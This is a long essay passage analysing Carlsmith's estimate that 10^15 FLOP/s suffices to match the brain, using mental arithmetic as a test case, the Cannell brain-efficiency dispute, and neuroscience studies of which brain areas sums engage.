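Moravec had to explain why people are slow at arithmetic because he took his estimate as a measure of the brain's power. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, makes a weaker claim that needs no such explanation. Carlsmith claims that some speed, probably no more than 10^15 FLOP/s, is enough for a computer with the right software to do any cognitive task that the brain can do. This can be true even if people are very bad at some of those tasks. But because the claim is weaker, it reveals less about the brain, and about when machines will match it, than readers might infer from the number alone.

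### Counting the bricks

Carlsmith defines a task by its inputs and outputs, usually with a time limit. One of his examples is to read new problems from the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, and within six hours write answers that would earn a perfect score. Another is to take a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and, within a week, review it as well as the average reviewer. Matching Sanz's multiplication record would also qualify. The machine can get from input to output by any method, and it doesn't have to be conscious or be a "superbrain" that matches the best human performance on every task at once.

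The claim requires only that enough floating-point operations could produce the same results as the brain. The brain need not perform such operations itself or resemble a computer in any other way. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and internal communication it needs to keep its arithmetic units busy, so a real machine rated at 10^15 FLOP/s could still fail to match the brain.

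He uses a bridge to explain the difference between enough and necessary. Suppose you want to build a bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You can study only an old bridge. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks, and if it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. Either way, you might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough. A better design might need far fewer, but you can't learn how many fewer from the old bridge. The brain resembles the steel bridge, because an estimate has to convert the work of its cells into kinds of operations they may never perform.

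If the estimate is right, 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match Sanz's record. About ten per second would also be enough, so the minimum is no higher than that. Neither number describes what Sanz's brain was doing.

### The hardest task sets the budget

Let m(T) be the lowest speed at which any program could do task T as well as a person does it. A speed F is enough for everything people do only if it is at least as high as m(T) for every task:

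F ≥ the largest m(T).

The most demanding task sets this threshold, so an easy task cannot lower it. Multiplication is an easy task, because a computer needs only about one simple operation per digit step to keep up with Sanz. For that task, 10^15 FLOP/s is about 10^14 times what is needed.

Slow arithmetic can't count against a claim that a certain amount of computing is enough to match people, because slower multiplication takes less computing to match. Arithmetic could refute such a claim only if it were extremely fast. For example, 10^15 FLOP/s would not be enough to match someone who could multiply 10^16 pairs of numbers per second.

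Several other tasks that programs do roughly as well as people also need far less than 10^15.

| Task | Operations per second that are enough, or nearly so |
|---|---|
| Multiplying eight-digit numbers at Sanz's pace | about 10 |
| Playing chess at Kasparov's level, with Stockfish 8 | 5 × 10^7 to 10^8 |
| Detecting edges and movement as the retina does, by Moravec's estimate | 10^9 |
| Sorting ten photographs a second into 1,000 categories | 10^10 |

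The last figure comes from EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network that Carlsmith uses for one of his estimates. People recognise many more kinds of object than the network does and misread unusual pictures less often, so he allows up to 1,000 times as much computing for fully human performance, which is still only 10^13 FLOP/s.

How a task is defined can greatly change how much computation it requires. Two neural networks predict the exact impulses that the retina's output cells send, instead of just detecting edges and movement. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10^13 and 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith is very unsure about the scaling and suspects that the networks are larger than the task requires.

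His figure of 10^15 FLOP/s doesn't come from any of these tasks. He relies mainly on counting synaptic events and estimating the computation needed to model each one, which converts the brain's activity into a computer's operations. The argument from the hardest task explains why slow mental arithmetic doesn't refute the estimate, but it leaves open which task is hardest. Until someone finds a task that needs something like 10^15 FLOP/s, the true requirement could be far lower.

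Carlsmith reasons in the same way about missing brain tissue. The cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, yet a very few people have none, and according to some reports their intelligence is only mildly affected. In a study of patients who had one hemisphere removed to treat severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 cases. Carlsmith still does not lower his estimate, because the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, probably depend on it. He also thinks evolution would be unlikely to preserve large, resource-intensive parts that no task needs, and he expects that people could construct tasks that require most of the brain.

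### A task that might need most of the brain

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, went further. According to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), he thought it likely that the brain does at least one task, for some inputs, by a method that is within a factor of ten or a hundred of the most efficient possible and that uses a substantial part of the brain's computing resources.

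He did not name such a task. He argues that most methods do reasonably well on some family of cases, and that people face so many tasks and inputs that a few nearly ideal matches between method and task should turn up, even if they are rare. He compares the brain to a computer from the 1960s, which would already have run some programs, such as those for sorting lists, in close to the best possible way. His other example is deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true. The crudest method tries all 2^n combinations, about a billion when n is 30. Cleverer methods are far faster on many formulas, but computer scientists broadly agree that no method does much better on all of them.

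A little algebra shows what would follow if Christiano is right. Let C be the speed a computer would need to copy the brain's own methods when the whole brain is at work. Let u be the share of C that a task uses, and k the number of times more work the brain's method takes than the best possible one. Then

m(T) = C × u / k.

Suppose that C is 10^15 FLOP/s, that the task uses half the brain, and that the brain's method takes 100 times as much work as the best one. The task then needs at least 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, so no slower computer could do everything a person can. The sufficient speed would be at most 200 times the necessary one, a small gap by the standards of these estimates. Christiano concluded that requiring the computer to work in a brain-like way makes little difference to the figure.

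Sanz's multiplication is clearly not the task he had in mind. With m(T) at about 10, u/k is 10^-14. If Sanz's whole brain worked on the product, his method took 10^14 times as much work as necessary. If the method was perfect, it used less than a thousandth of one neuron's share of the brain's capacity. At least one neuron must have been involved, and even if only one was, the method took about a thousand times as much work as necessary.

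Christiano needs the brain to do only one task efficiently among a great many, so its inefficiency at arithmetic doesn't refute him. That inefficiency does weaken his comparison with old computers. A programmer in the 1960s could devote a whole machine to sorting, but years of training don't let a person devote a whole brain to arithmetic with anything like the same effect. The efficient task might also be an odd one that nobody wants a machine to do, since Christiano considers every possible input and measure of success to find it. In that case, matching people at everything would take at least 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, but matching them at research or office work might take less. Carlsmith reports Christiano's expectation without having investigated it.

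### What "equivalent" could mean

The quantity C above is one of several things people may mean by a computer "equivalent" to the brain. Carlsmith argues that the word has no settled meaning here, just as nobody can say how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge without knowing the purpose of the comparison. He groups the possible meanings into four concepts.

On the simplest version of this view, an estimate gives the lowest speed at which a computer could do everything the brain does, by any method. This is again the largest m(T), so slow arithmetic isn't evidence against a high estimate. Carlsmith finds some evidence that Moravec and Kurzweil meant this. If so, Moravec didn't need to call arithmetic an unfair test, because arithmetic is the easiest task on the list and doesn't determine the maximum.

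The second concept adds the condition that the computer works somewhat like the brain. Carlsmith estimates the computing power needed for a model with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each playing roughly the same role as the original. His median is around 10^15 FLOP/s, with a 15 per cent chance that less than 10^13 would be enough and a 5 per cent chance that the model would need more than 10^21. A sufficiently faithful model of Sanz's brain would multiply no faster than Sanz does, however many operations it used, so slow arithmetic is to be expected under this concept.

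It is hard to decide how faithful the model should be. Carlsmith gives the example of the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the video game *Donkey Kong*. A copy could reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates built from them, or only the overall design. The game plays the same on all of these versions, but each needs a different number of operations.

The third concept covers only machines that some process could produce, such as the first ones engineers will build to do these tasks, or those that an engineer "as good as evolution" could design. Slow arithmetic is weak evidence here, because natural selection never favoured long multiplication. At most, the example suggests that a process not aimed at a task can produce a machine that does it wastefully, and this is no reason to lower the figure.

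Under the fourth concept, an analogy with engineered computers, the brain has a speed in the same sense that a chip does. Slow mental arithmetic matters most to this concept, but Carlsmith never mentions it when discussing the concept. He begins with the simplest version, the number of operations the brain performs per second. That number depends on what the person counting treats as a basic operation. Ion channels, the tiny gates in a neuron's membrane, open and close far more often than impulses reach synapses, so counting channel openings gives a much higher number than counting those impulses.

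Another version of the estimate counts the additions and multiplications that the brain's physical processes literally carry out. A synapse might count as adding when it changes the voltage of the receiving cell. People's slowness at mental arithmetic doesn't rule out a vast number of such additions, because nobody can choose a synapse and use it to add 7 and 8. Whether most of these events do useful work is a separate dispute. Much of what neurons do may also not correspond to simple arithmetic, and anyone who counts the operations needed to imitate it is again estimating how much computation a brain-like model needs.

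Carlsmith finds one further version more promising. It defines an unfamiliar machine's capacity as the lowest speed in FLOP/s that would be enough for any useful task a programmer of unlimited skill could make the machine do. In the notes from Open Philanthropy, Christiano had proposed that a good definition, applied to a chip that performs 10^14 FLOP/s, should give 10^14 and not the much larger number needed to model every transistor. This version meets that standard because even a perfect programmer can't get more operations out of a chip than it performs.

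Arithmetic is an easy way to demonstrate a chip's capacity, because a program can keep the chip multiplying almost continuously. It is less clear what programming a brain would mean. If it means teaching by speech, writing and practice, competitive calculators are about as well programmed for arithmetic as anyone has been, and the fastest class reaches 21 digit steps per second. Judged by arithmetic alone, a brain would have a capacity of around 20 FLOP/s. The true figure may be vastly higher, since the definition depends on the most demanding task, but anyone who claims 10^15 FLOP/s needs evidence from another task.

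The owner of a chip can use its full capacity for graphics one day and accounts the next. Slow arithmetic shows that, however large the brain's capacity is, no known training lets people redirect it this way, which limits the analogy between brain and chip. Saying that the brain "performs 10^15 operations per second" is therefore misleading if it suggests that a person can use those operations for any work they choose.

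Programming a brain could instead mean changing its physical state directly. Carlsmith would allow some changes but not completely remoulding the brain into a different device, which excludes the rewiring by Moravec's mad designer. A milder intervention might adjust the strength of every synapse without changing the wiring. Such a brain might multiply much faster than a trained one, but nobody knows by how much. Carlsmith has not worked out exactly where the limit on allowed changes should lie.

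### Whether a sufficient speed can guide forecasts

One objection is that a claim of sufficiency is too weak to be useful. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, so is 10^16 or 10^30. Carlsmith (2020) points out in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* that the lowest adequate speed could also be below all the estimates. Machines slower than the estimates might therefore match people, and faster ones might still fail to, because someone has to create the software.

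Mental arithmetic shows how wrong a forecast can be if it treats a sufficient speed as a necessary one. Suppose someone in 1940 had predicted that machines would multiply as fast as people only when they reached 10^15 operations per second. By Moravec's account, machines had mastered arithmetic by around 1950, so the prediction would have been more than half a century late, even though 10^15 would still have been a correct estimate of a sufficient speed.

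The objection is less damaging if the aim is to find out whether hardware is holding machines back. An upper limit suits that purpose, and how useful it is depends on how confident people can be in it. Carlsmith gives less than a 10 per cent chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. Christiano was very confident that 10^20 FLOP/s would be enough, for reasons that don't depend on how well people perform any task. The brain can use at most about 10^20 molecules of ATP, the fuel of living cells, per second. According to notes from Open Philanthropy, he was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one floating-point operation.

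Such limits don't depend on finding the hardest task, but they aren't enough to estimate a date either. That also requires an estimate of the computation needed for training, the process by which a neural network learns from examples, because training runs the network many times. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19. Carlsmith produced his estimates partly for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, who was studying when it would become possible to train different kinds of AI system.

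For that use, the relevant speed is the one that the systems people build will need, which belongs to the third concept. A sufficient speed can stand in for it only if we also assume that engineers will use computing about as efficiently as evolution did. Arithmetic is a reason for caution about that assumption, because engineers needed about a hundred trillion times less computing for it than the brain is supposed to have. A similar reduction may not be possible for vision or scientific reasoning, and the sufficiency claim doesn't show whether it is.

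If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for any one of the brain's tasks, computers were already fast enough by 2020. That year the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 400 times the required speed. Any failure to do one of those tasks would then have come from its software, its memory or the movement of data inside it.

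## The view that most counted operations do little useful work

A speed of 10^15 FLOP/s could be far more than is needed for everything the brain does. Mental arithmetic suggests this might be so, since a brain at the working value performs about 10^14 counted operations for each of Sanz's digit steps, while a computer needs only one. If so many operations achieve so little, the count may measure how much computation it takes to model neurons, rather than how much thinking the neurons do. People also construct proofs, plan budgets and argue about law slowly, one step at a time, holding a few intermediate results in mind. If those steps waste operations on the same scale, machines could match human reasoning with a tiny fraction of 10^15 FLOP/s.

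Some writers on AI already expect human-level AI to need relatively little computing power. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that a machine could match a person's quality and speed of thought with extremely little computing power. Byrnes's own estimate is higher. Carlsmith allowed for 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, which Byrnes narrows to 10^13 to 10^14. He calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound on what human-level AI needs. If the argument from arithmetic worked, the figure could be much lower.

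### Modelling a machine and doing its job

A reader commenting on AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* illustrates the sceptic's distinction with the Zilog Z80, a processor used in many 1980s home computers. An embedded processor from the early 2000s can reproduce everything a Z80 does. Simulating three large molecules and the couple of thousand molecules around them in real time takes a far more powerful machine, even though the molecules don't do more meaningful computation than the Z80.

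The Z80 can also supply both sides of the comparison. It has about 8,500 transistors and, in the comment, runs at 3.5 million clock cycles per second. Suppose that a physical simulation recalculates the state of every transistor once per nanosecond and spends 100 operations on each. It then needs

8,500 × 100 × 10^9 = 8.5 × 10^14 operations per second,

which is nearly the working value for a human brain. The Z80 itself executes less than a million instructions per second. If it spends 100 clock cycles on each digit step, it completes 35,000 digit steps per second and would finish one of Sanz's products in about four thousandths of a second.

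| What the observer counts in a Z80 | Per second | Per digit step |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, at most | 9 × 10^5 | 25 |
| Transistor switchings, at one per transistor per cycle | 3 × 10^10 | 850,000 |
| Operations in the physical simulation | 8.5 × 10^14 | 2.4 × 10^10 |

The 100 operations and 100 cycles are only plausible guesses, but changing either tenfold would not alter the pattern. The Z80 calculates thousands of times faster than any person, yet an observer who had only the bottom row would find a ratio of 24 billion and might conclude that it was terrible at arithmetic.

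Estimates for the brain vary with the level of detail in the same way. AI Impacts lists three from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of what it would take to emulate a whole brain. A network of simplified neurons would need 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour 10^22, and one that included their chemistry 10^25. The gap for Sanz would be a factor of about 10^17, 10^21 or 10^24, although his brain and his multiplication are the same in every case.

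The 10^15 estimate, however, leaves out nearly all the chemistry and electricity and counts each synaptic event as about one operation, so it is more like the count of transistor switchings rather than a physical simulation. The Z80 needs under a million switchings per digit step, while the brain needs 10^14 operations. The example therefore shows how a count can exceed the useful work, but not that the brain's count does so by a factor of 10^14. Something else has to account for the remaining factor of about a hundred million.

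Two neuroscientists interviewed for Carlsmith's research gave the sceptic's view some support. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation with Professor Anthony Zador* (2019), Zador compares copying intelligence to building a car using an existing one as a template. The builder needs an engine and wheels but can ignore the thread count on the bolts, which matters only for repairing the original. Zador thinks simple models, in which a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, capture what neurons contribute to information processing.

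Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Eve Marder* (2020) describes a circuit whose job is much simpler than its biology. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce rhythms that move the muscles. In 1980, neuroscientists had a wiring diagram for one of these rhythms and a fairly good idea of how it worked, but they did not understand the biological machinery behind it. Marder says that a three-phase rhythm is not very hard to model. A machine that replaced this circuit could evidently ignore much of what the cells do. Extending that conclusion to a whole brain is riskier, because nobody can describe the brain's job as briefly.

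### The dispute over *Brain Efficiency*

The most direct debate about how much work a synaptic event does centered on *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by Jacob Cannell, founder of the computing company Vast.ai. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the best that physics allows for a computer of its size and power. He treats each synaptic event as roughly one multiplication by a stored strength, or at most a few operations, and concludes that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 low- to medium-precision multiply-and-adds per second. He estimates that the better synapses have about eight bits of precision, enough to distinguish 256 levels.

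Other specialists find the figure per event reasonable. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter*, he said that between 1 and 100 low-precision operations per event sounded about right and that such an estimate would be hard to get very wrong. Adam Marblestone, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, thought that thousands would be very strange, partly because a synapse contains only a limited number of mechanisms and each is somewhat random. Both were judging how much computation a model of a synapse needs, so a sceptic can accept their numbers and still question how much of that computation the brain's tasks require.

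In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), which announced a contest for the best technical scrutiny of Cannell's essay, one commenter accused him of confusing the computation needed to model a synapse with the computation the synapse performs. Even if simulating the particles in a container of gas took at least 10^15 FLOP/s, the particles would not be performing 10^15 FLOP/s. A machine rated at a million FLOP/s can multiply any million pairs of numbers every second and return the results, but nobody can use synaptic events that way. The commenter also expected that many neurons could be removed without much effect on what the brain computes, since engineers can often remove large parts of an artificial neural network and leave its behaviour almost unchanged.

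Cannell replied that the same complaint applies to ordinary chips. Most of the multiplications in a student's first experiment on a graphics processor may involve numbers at or near zero, yet engineers still quote the chip's full speed. He considers how well a program uses the hardware to be a question about software. This is a fair defence of counting synaptic events as a hardware measure, but nobody can check the brain's figure of 10^15 by running a better program, as they could with a chip's rating.

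That difference led to the commenter's other objection, that people can't reassign neurons as freely as transistors. Cannell called this nonsense. He said that synapses grow and shrink and new ones form, while a chip's transistors stay where the factory put them. He therefore thought the brain combines the flexibility of a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture with the efficiency of one built for a single job. The commenter replied that the comparison was about design, since engineers can arrange transistors in many more ways than a brain can rearrange its neurons in a lifetime. The modest gains from years of abacus training favour the commenter's view.

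By the end, Cannell and the commenter disagreed less than their tone suggested. The commenter still argued that nobody had shown that human thought requires any of those 10^15 operations. Cannell thought it obvious that thought requires some of them, but agreed that how many it requires is a separate question from how many the hardware can perform. His estimate can therefore be correct even if the gap is real. He also argued that the brain uses its operations well, citing the success of artificial neural networks and reasoning that evolution had improved the brain's wiring and learning methods for as long as it had improved the hardware. By Moravec's reasoning, the argument from evolution doesn't extend to long multiplication.

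### Calculating in a few cycles

Cannell had already defended the brain's arithmetic in the discussion under an earlier essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). *A Decade Later* (2025), published by his company, restates that essay's thesis that the brain is a general-purpose learning system rather than a patchwork of modules programmed by genes. Slow arithmetic is awkward for this thesis because one might expect a general-purpose learner to learn sums well.

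Cannell answered that people calculate quickly for such slow hardware. He put the brain's clock rate at 100 cycles per second at most, and nearer ten for operations that involve memory. He conceded that most people can work out in under a second only about as much as a three-bit machine could handle. A reader objected that mechanical calculators ran even more slowly and still beat almost everyone, including accountants with decades of practice. Cannell replied that the tasks weren't comparable, because a person first has to turn sights or sounds into numbers. He said the calculation itself was trivial and probably took a handful of cycles or even one. He concluded that the brain can learn to do simple sums in close to the fewest possible cycles, but that its hardware suits approximate answers, so people have to memorise exact ones.

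Champions' timings support Cannell's point about cycles. At 100 cycles per second, Sanz's digit steps take about 13 cycles each, and those of the flash anzan class take just under five. But, as with Kurzweil's slow neurons, a few cycles can contain an enormous number of operations. Cannell's defence explains why the brain can't do many steps per second, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's question of why each step coincides with so much activity.

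Reading the digits doesn't explain it either. EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 operations to classify a photograph. If recognising a digit took as many, and Sanz had to look at one again for every digit step, reading would account for a hundred-thousandth of the 10^14 operations. Even with Carlsmith's generous allowance of 1,000 times more for fully human vision, reading would account for only about one per cent. The need for exact answers may explain more of the activity, because averaging over 100 noisy cells reduces their error only tenfold. Neither Cannell nor anyone in the discussion estimated how much redundancy exact sums would need.

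### Three meanings of "inefficient"

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from the word "inefficient", which can refer to the energy each operation uses, the number of operations used to produce each result, or the share of a machine's capacity that a given job can use. A brain can be very efficient by one of these measures and very inefficient by another. Cannell lists more kinds of efficiency at the start of his essay and says that he does not directly address how well the brain's learned methods suit important tasks.

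The contest was mainly about energy. Cannell puts the brain's power at about 10 watts, so at 10^15 operations per second, each operation would use 10^-14 joules. A graphics processor of 2021 with similar throughput used about 300 watts, or 30 times as much energy per operation. Another commenter could not believe that the brain was anywhere near a physical limit, because transmitting one impulse across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules, which the cell must then pump back. Cannell answered that a synapse stores a strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it, and that even an ideal digital circuit would need about 100,000 times the smallest useful unit of energy to do the same.

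The contest weakened Cannell's claims about physical limits. One contestant, DaemonicSigil, had argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that the true limits are much lower. Another, spxtr, gave the example of a 100-metre coaxial cable that loses 0.9 watts as heat while carrying up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the minimum Cannell had derived for wires. The organiser, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, reports in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) that he had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view but became much more sceptical, though he still found many of the points about practical trade-offs sensible.

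The outcome matters little for arithmetic. Each digit step would still involve 10^14 synaptic events, a very large number, whether each event used the least energy that physics allows or a million times more.

Engineered machines also use different shares of their capacity on different jobs. Cannell gives the example of a graphics processor that can do about 1,000 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one number from memory. When it multiplies two large tables of numbers, it uses each number many times, so its arithmetic units stay busy. When it multiplies one table by a single column, it uses each number in the table once, so about 999 in every 1,000 of its possible operations go unused, although its rated speed is the same.

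| Measure | Brain at 10^15 operations per second | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 10^-14 joules | 3 × 10^-13 joules |
| Operations per digit step | 10^14 | about 1 |
| Share of capacity a job can use | unknown for sums | nearly all, or about a thousandth, depending on the job |

The 10^14 in the middle row could come from a wasteful method, a small usable share of the brain, or both. If only a millionth of Sanz's brain works on the product, each digit step takes 10^8 operations, and the rest of the brain may be doing something useful, such as keeping him upright and watching the room. The gap is the same size either way, but the sceptic's conclusion depends on the cause. If the method is wasteful, a machine could get the same result with much less computing, whereas a small usable share means only that most of the brain was busy elsewhere or idle, and another task might need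 it. It is hard to tell which explanation applies from the brain's energy use, because it hardly changes when a person starts a sum.

### From sums to other reasoning

The sceptic's argument requires the brain to waste operations on other tasks as well as arithmetic. But if the brain wasted them by the same factor of 10^14 on every task, an estimate of 10^15 operations per second would shrink to ten, and nobody thinks a machine that slow could review a scientific paper in a week. The waste must therefore be smaller for at least some kinds of reasoning, and arithmetic can't show how much smaller.

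The inference can hold even roughly only if the brain does other reasoning with the same kind of machinery as arithmetic, if the gap in arithmetic comes mainly from wasteful methods rather than unused capacity, and if each step of other reasoning would take a computer little computation. The last condition is the most doubtful. Mathematicians know the most efficient way to do a digit step, or something very close to it, and the knowledge required fits in a times table with 100 entries. But a doctor who notices that two symptoms belong together, or a mathematician who guesses which theorem will help, is choosing from a vast store of knowledge by a method nobody can write down. Such a step may take as long as 7 × 8 and feel no harder, yet require billions of times more computation.

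Some reasoning meets the conditions. Working out a tax bill from fixed rules, or checking a formal proof line by line, consists of small, exact steps, and computers have long done both with little computing power. For these tasks the sceptic is probably right that 10^15 FLOP/s is far more than necessary. Finding a proof is different because the difficulty is in choosing among an enormous number of possible steps.

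*10 quick takes about AGI* proposes adding up the neurons devoted to tasks that AI systems already do about as well as people, which avoids having to estimate how many of the brain's operations are useful. If those neurons make up 20 per cent of the brain, human-level AI should need roughly five times the computing power of those systems. The post puts the visual cortex at 280 million neurons out of 80 billion, or 0.35 per cent. If EfficientNet-B2's 10^10 FLOP/s were enough to replace it, the whole brain would need about 3 × 10^12. If arithmetic occupied the same share of neurons, the ten operations per second that match Sanz would scale up to about 3,000 FLOP/s. The choice of task can therefore change the estimate by a factor of a billion. Combining many tasks, as the post suggests, avoids the absurdly low answer because the demanding tasks dominate the total.

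Inferring the computing power needed for one task from that of the whole brain fails for the same reason. In an online exchange about self-driving cars, Christiano started from another person's view that a brain is as effective as 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. He supposed that people use more than 1 per cent of their brains when driving, and concluded that a program running at 10^14 FLOP/s would have little chance of driving as well as a person. He then admitted that the inference was probably unjustified. Applied to arithmetic, it would give far too high a figure, since 1 per cent of the working value is 10^13 FLOP/s and Sanz's multiplication needs about ten.

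Arithmetic is also a poor sample of human thought because people cite it for being an extreme case. Humans would probably be slow at sums whether the hardest human reasoning needed 10^15 FLOP/s or only 10^9, so their slowness gives little reason to prefer either figure.

Evidence from several tasks, chosen without regard to how badly people do them, would be stronger. Chess gives the sceptic some support, since better programs brought Kasparov's level of play within reach of a 1990s home computer. The engineer K. Eric Drexler compared several narrow AI tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded, according to AI Impacts, that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. This supports a requirement below the working value, but not one anywhere near 10^14 times lower. Language models allow a more direct test, because engineers know how many operations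 a model uses for each piece of text it produces.

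## How much of the brain works on a sum

The gap includes every operation in Sanz's brain, even those unrelated to his multiplication. If only a hundredth of the brain works on a sum, the gap falls from about 10^14 operations per digit step to about 10^12. Brain injuries, scans and measurements of energy use give only indirect evidence of the true share.

### Words, written digits and quantities

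Neurologists have known for more than a century that damage to the left parietal lobe, towards the upper back of the brain's left half, can ruin a person's arithmetic. The loss is often partial. Some patients can still subtract but can no longer multiply, and others have the opposite problem. Both patterns would be hard to explain if a single set of circuits handled every kind of sum.

The French neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed the triple-code model in the 1990s. In this model, the brain represents a number as a word ("seven"), as a written digit (7) and as an approximate quantity. According to *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia*, the model places quantities in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe on each side of the brain. It links number words to the left angular gyrus, a nearby fold.

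Different sums should then depend on different codes. Children learn the times table by reciting it, so an adult would retrieve "seven eights are fifty-six" as a string of words, without considering the size of the numbers. Most people don't learn subtractions by heart, so they have to work with quantities. *Numerical cognition*, an analysis of 28 imaging studies, 12 brain-stimulation studies and 12 studies of patients, sets out the model's predictions for single-digit sums. Multiplication should use the left angular gyrus and nearby language areas, subtraction should use the intraparietal sulci on both sides, and addition should use all of these. Sanz had to recall products and add to a running total, so his calculation should have used all of these areas.

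Cohen and Dehaene (1996) studied a patient whose brain halves could no longer communicate normally after a stroke in the rear part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins them. A digit that appears to the left of where such a patient is looking reaches only the right half of the brain. The right half could tell that 5 is smaller than 6, but the patient could not read the two digits aloud or add them. It seems that both halves recognise digits and quantities, but only the left can name the digits and do exact sums.

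Studies of larger groups of stroke patients mostly fit this picture. *Single-digit arithmetic processing* (Mihulowicz, Willmes and colleagues, 2014) reports on 45 people tested soon after a stroke. The site of the damage predicted poor arithmetic only in those with damage on the left. Problems with multiplication and addition were associated with damage deep in the brain, including its white matter, the fibres that connect one area to another. Problems with subtraction were associated with different sites. The right half of the brain probably contributes too. *Right-hemisphere (spatial?) acalculia and the influence of neglect* (Benavides-Varela, Pitteri and colleagues, 2014) compares 24 patients who had damage on the right with 12 healthy people. The patients did worse on a set of number tasks, even the 12 without neglect, a tendency to overlook things on one's left that could easily spoil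 written work.

The role of the angular gyrus is more doubtful. *Probing Our Built-in Calculator* reviews experiments in which researchers stimulated parts of the brain from outside the skull while people did sums. The results support a link between quantities and the intraparietal sulcus, but not between remembered products and the angular gyrus. *The two-network framework of number processing* defends the angular gyrus link with a newer study of stroke patients, in which damage to the connections between the angular gyrus and language areas impaired multiplication. Both findings could be correct, because a stroke can permanently cut an area off from the rest of the brain, whereas stimulation disturbs it only mildly and briefly.

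Brain injuries show which tissue a skill requires, but not how much tissue it uses. A small stroke in the white matter, for example, can impair a skill by disconnecting large undamaged areas. Estimates of the share of the brain used in mental arithmetic therefore have to come from healthy brains.

### The tissue that scans pick out

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in the oxygen content of blood. When neurons in an area become more active, the blood vessels usually bring more oxygen than the cells use, so the signal rises. Researchers scan people doing sums, scan them again at rest or during an easier task, and map the differences.

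*Add, subtract and multiply* (Istomina and Arsalidou, 2024) combined the results of 52 articles on adults to find where the reported peaks of activity coincided more often than chance would allow. All three operations involved the left parietal lobe, frontal areas that people also use to hold information in mind, and the insula, a deeply folded area that is active in many demanding tasks.

The results only partly support the triple-code model. Subtraction involved the right parietal lobe more than multiplication did, as the model predicts, but the analysis found no significant difference between multiplication and addition. It also did not find the angular gyrus among the areas for multiplication in adults. This may be because many of the original studies compared hard multiplications with easy ones, or new ones with practised ones. People recall products in both conditions, so activity due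 to recall would largely cancel out.

Istomina and Arsalidou also give the volume of each cluster where the studies agreed. The clusters add up to about 20 cubic centimetres for multiplication, 31 for subtraction and 33 for addition. Moravec used a brain volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, of which the clusters make up 1.3 per cent for multiplication and 2.2 per cent for addition. Their share of synaptic events could be two or three times higher, because much of the rest of the brain is white matter, which has few synapses.

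These volumes show how well the studies agree rather than how far activity spreads in any one person. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, found much wider changes when they scanned the same people repeatedly. Their 40 participants saw three numbers, such as 33, 38 and 48, and had to supply the next one by a fixed rule (the gaps are 5 and 10, so the next is 15 and the answer is 63). For comparison, they also decided whether the first letter in a row was a vowel, and most of them recalled events from their own lives. The signal rose or fell significantly during the sums or the remembering in 53 per cent of the grey matter the researchers examined. Grey matter contains most of the brain's synapses. Depending on what counts as taking part, a sum may involve anything from about 1 per cent of the brain to perhaps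 half of it. The participants were ordinary adults, and a champion's brain may work differently.

### The energy a sum uses

Measuring the whole brain's energy use avoids having to decide which areas to include. In the classic experiment, one of the few to use mental arithmetic, Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues studied 13 young men, all university students or staff (*The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, 1955). Each man breathed nitrous oxide through a mask while the researchers sampled the blood entering and leaving his brain. They calculated blood flow from the rate at which the brain absorbed the gas, then used the blood flow and the drop in the blood's oxygen to calculate the brain's oxygen use.

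They measured each man first at rest and then while he solved problems that an experimenter read aloud. The problems began five minutes before the second measurement and continued through its ten minutes, with a new one as soon as he answered the last. He couldn't speak through the mask, so every answer was a whole number from one to five, which he showed on his fingers. One man became so flustered that he could not solve even the simplest problem, and they left him out of the analysis. Another man's blood-flow measurement failed.

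On average, the brain used 4.0 cubic centimetres of oxygen per 100 grams of tissue per minute, both at rest and during the sums. Its blood flow did not change either. The men were clearly doing something different, since the electrical rhythms at their scalps became faster and weaker, their pulse rose from 73 to 78 beats per minute and their blood pressure went up.

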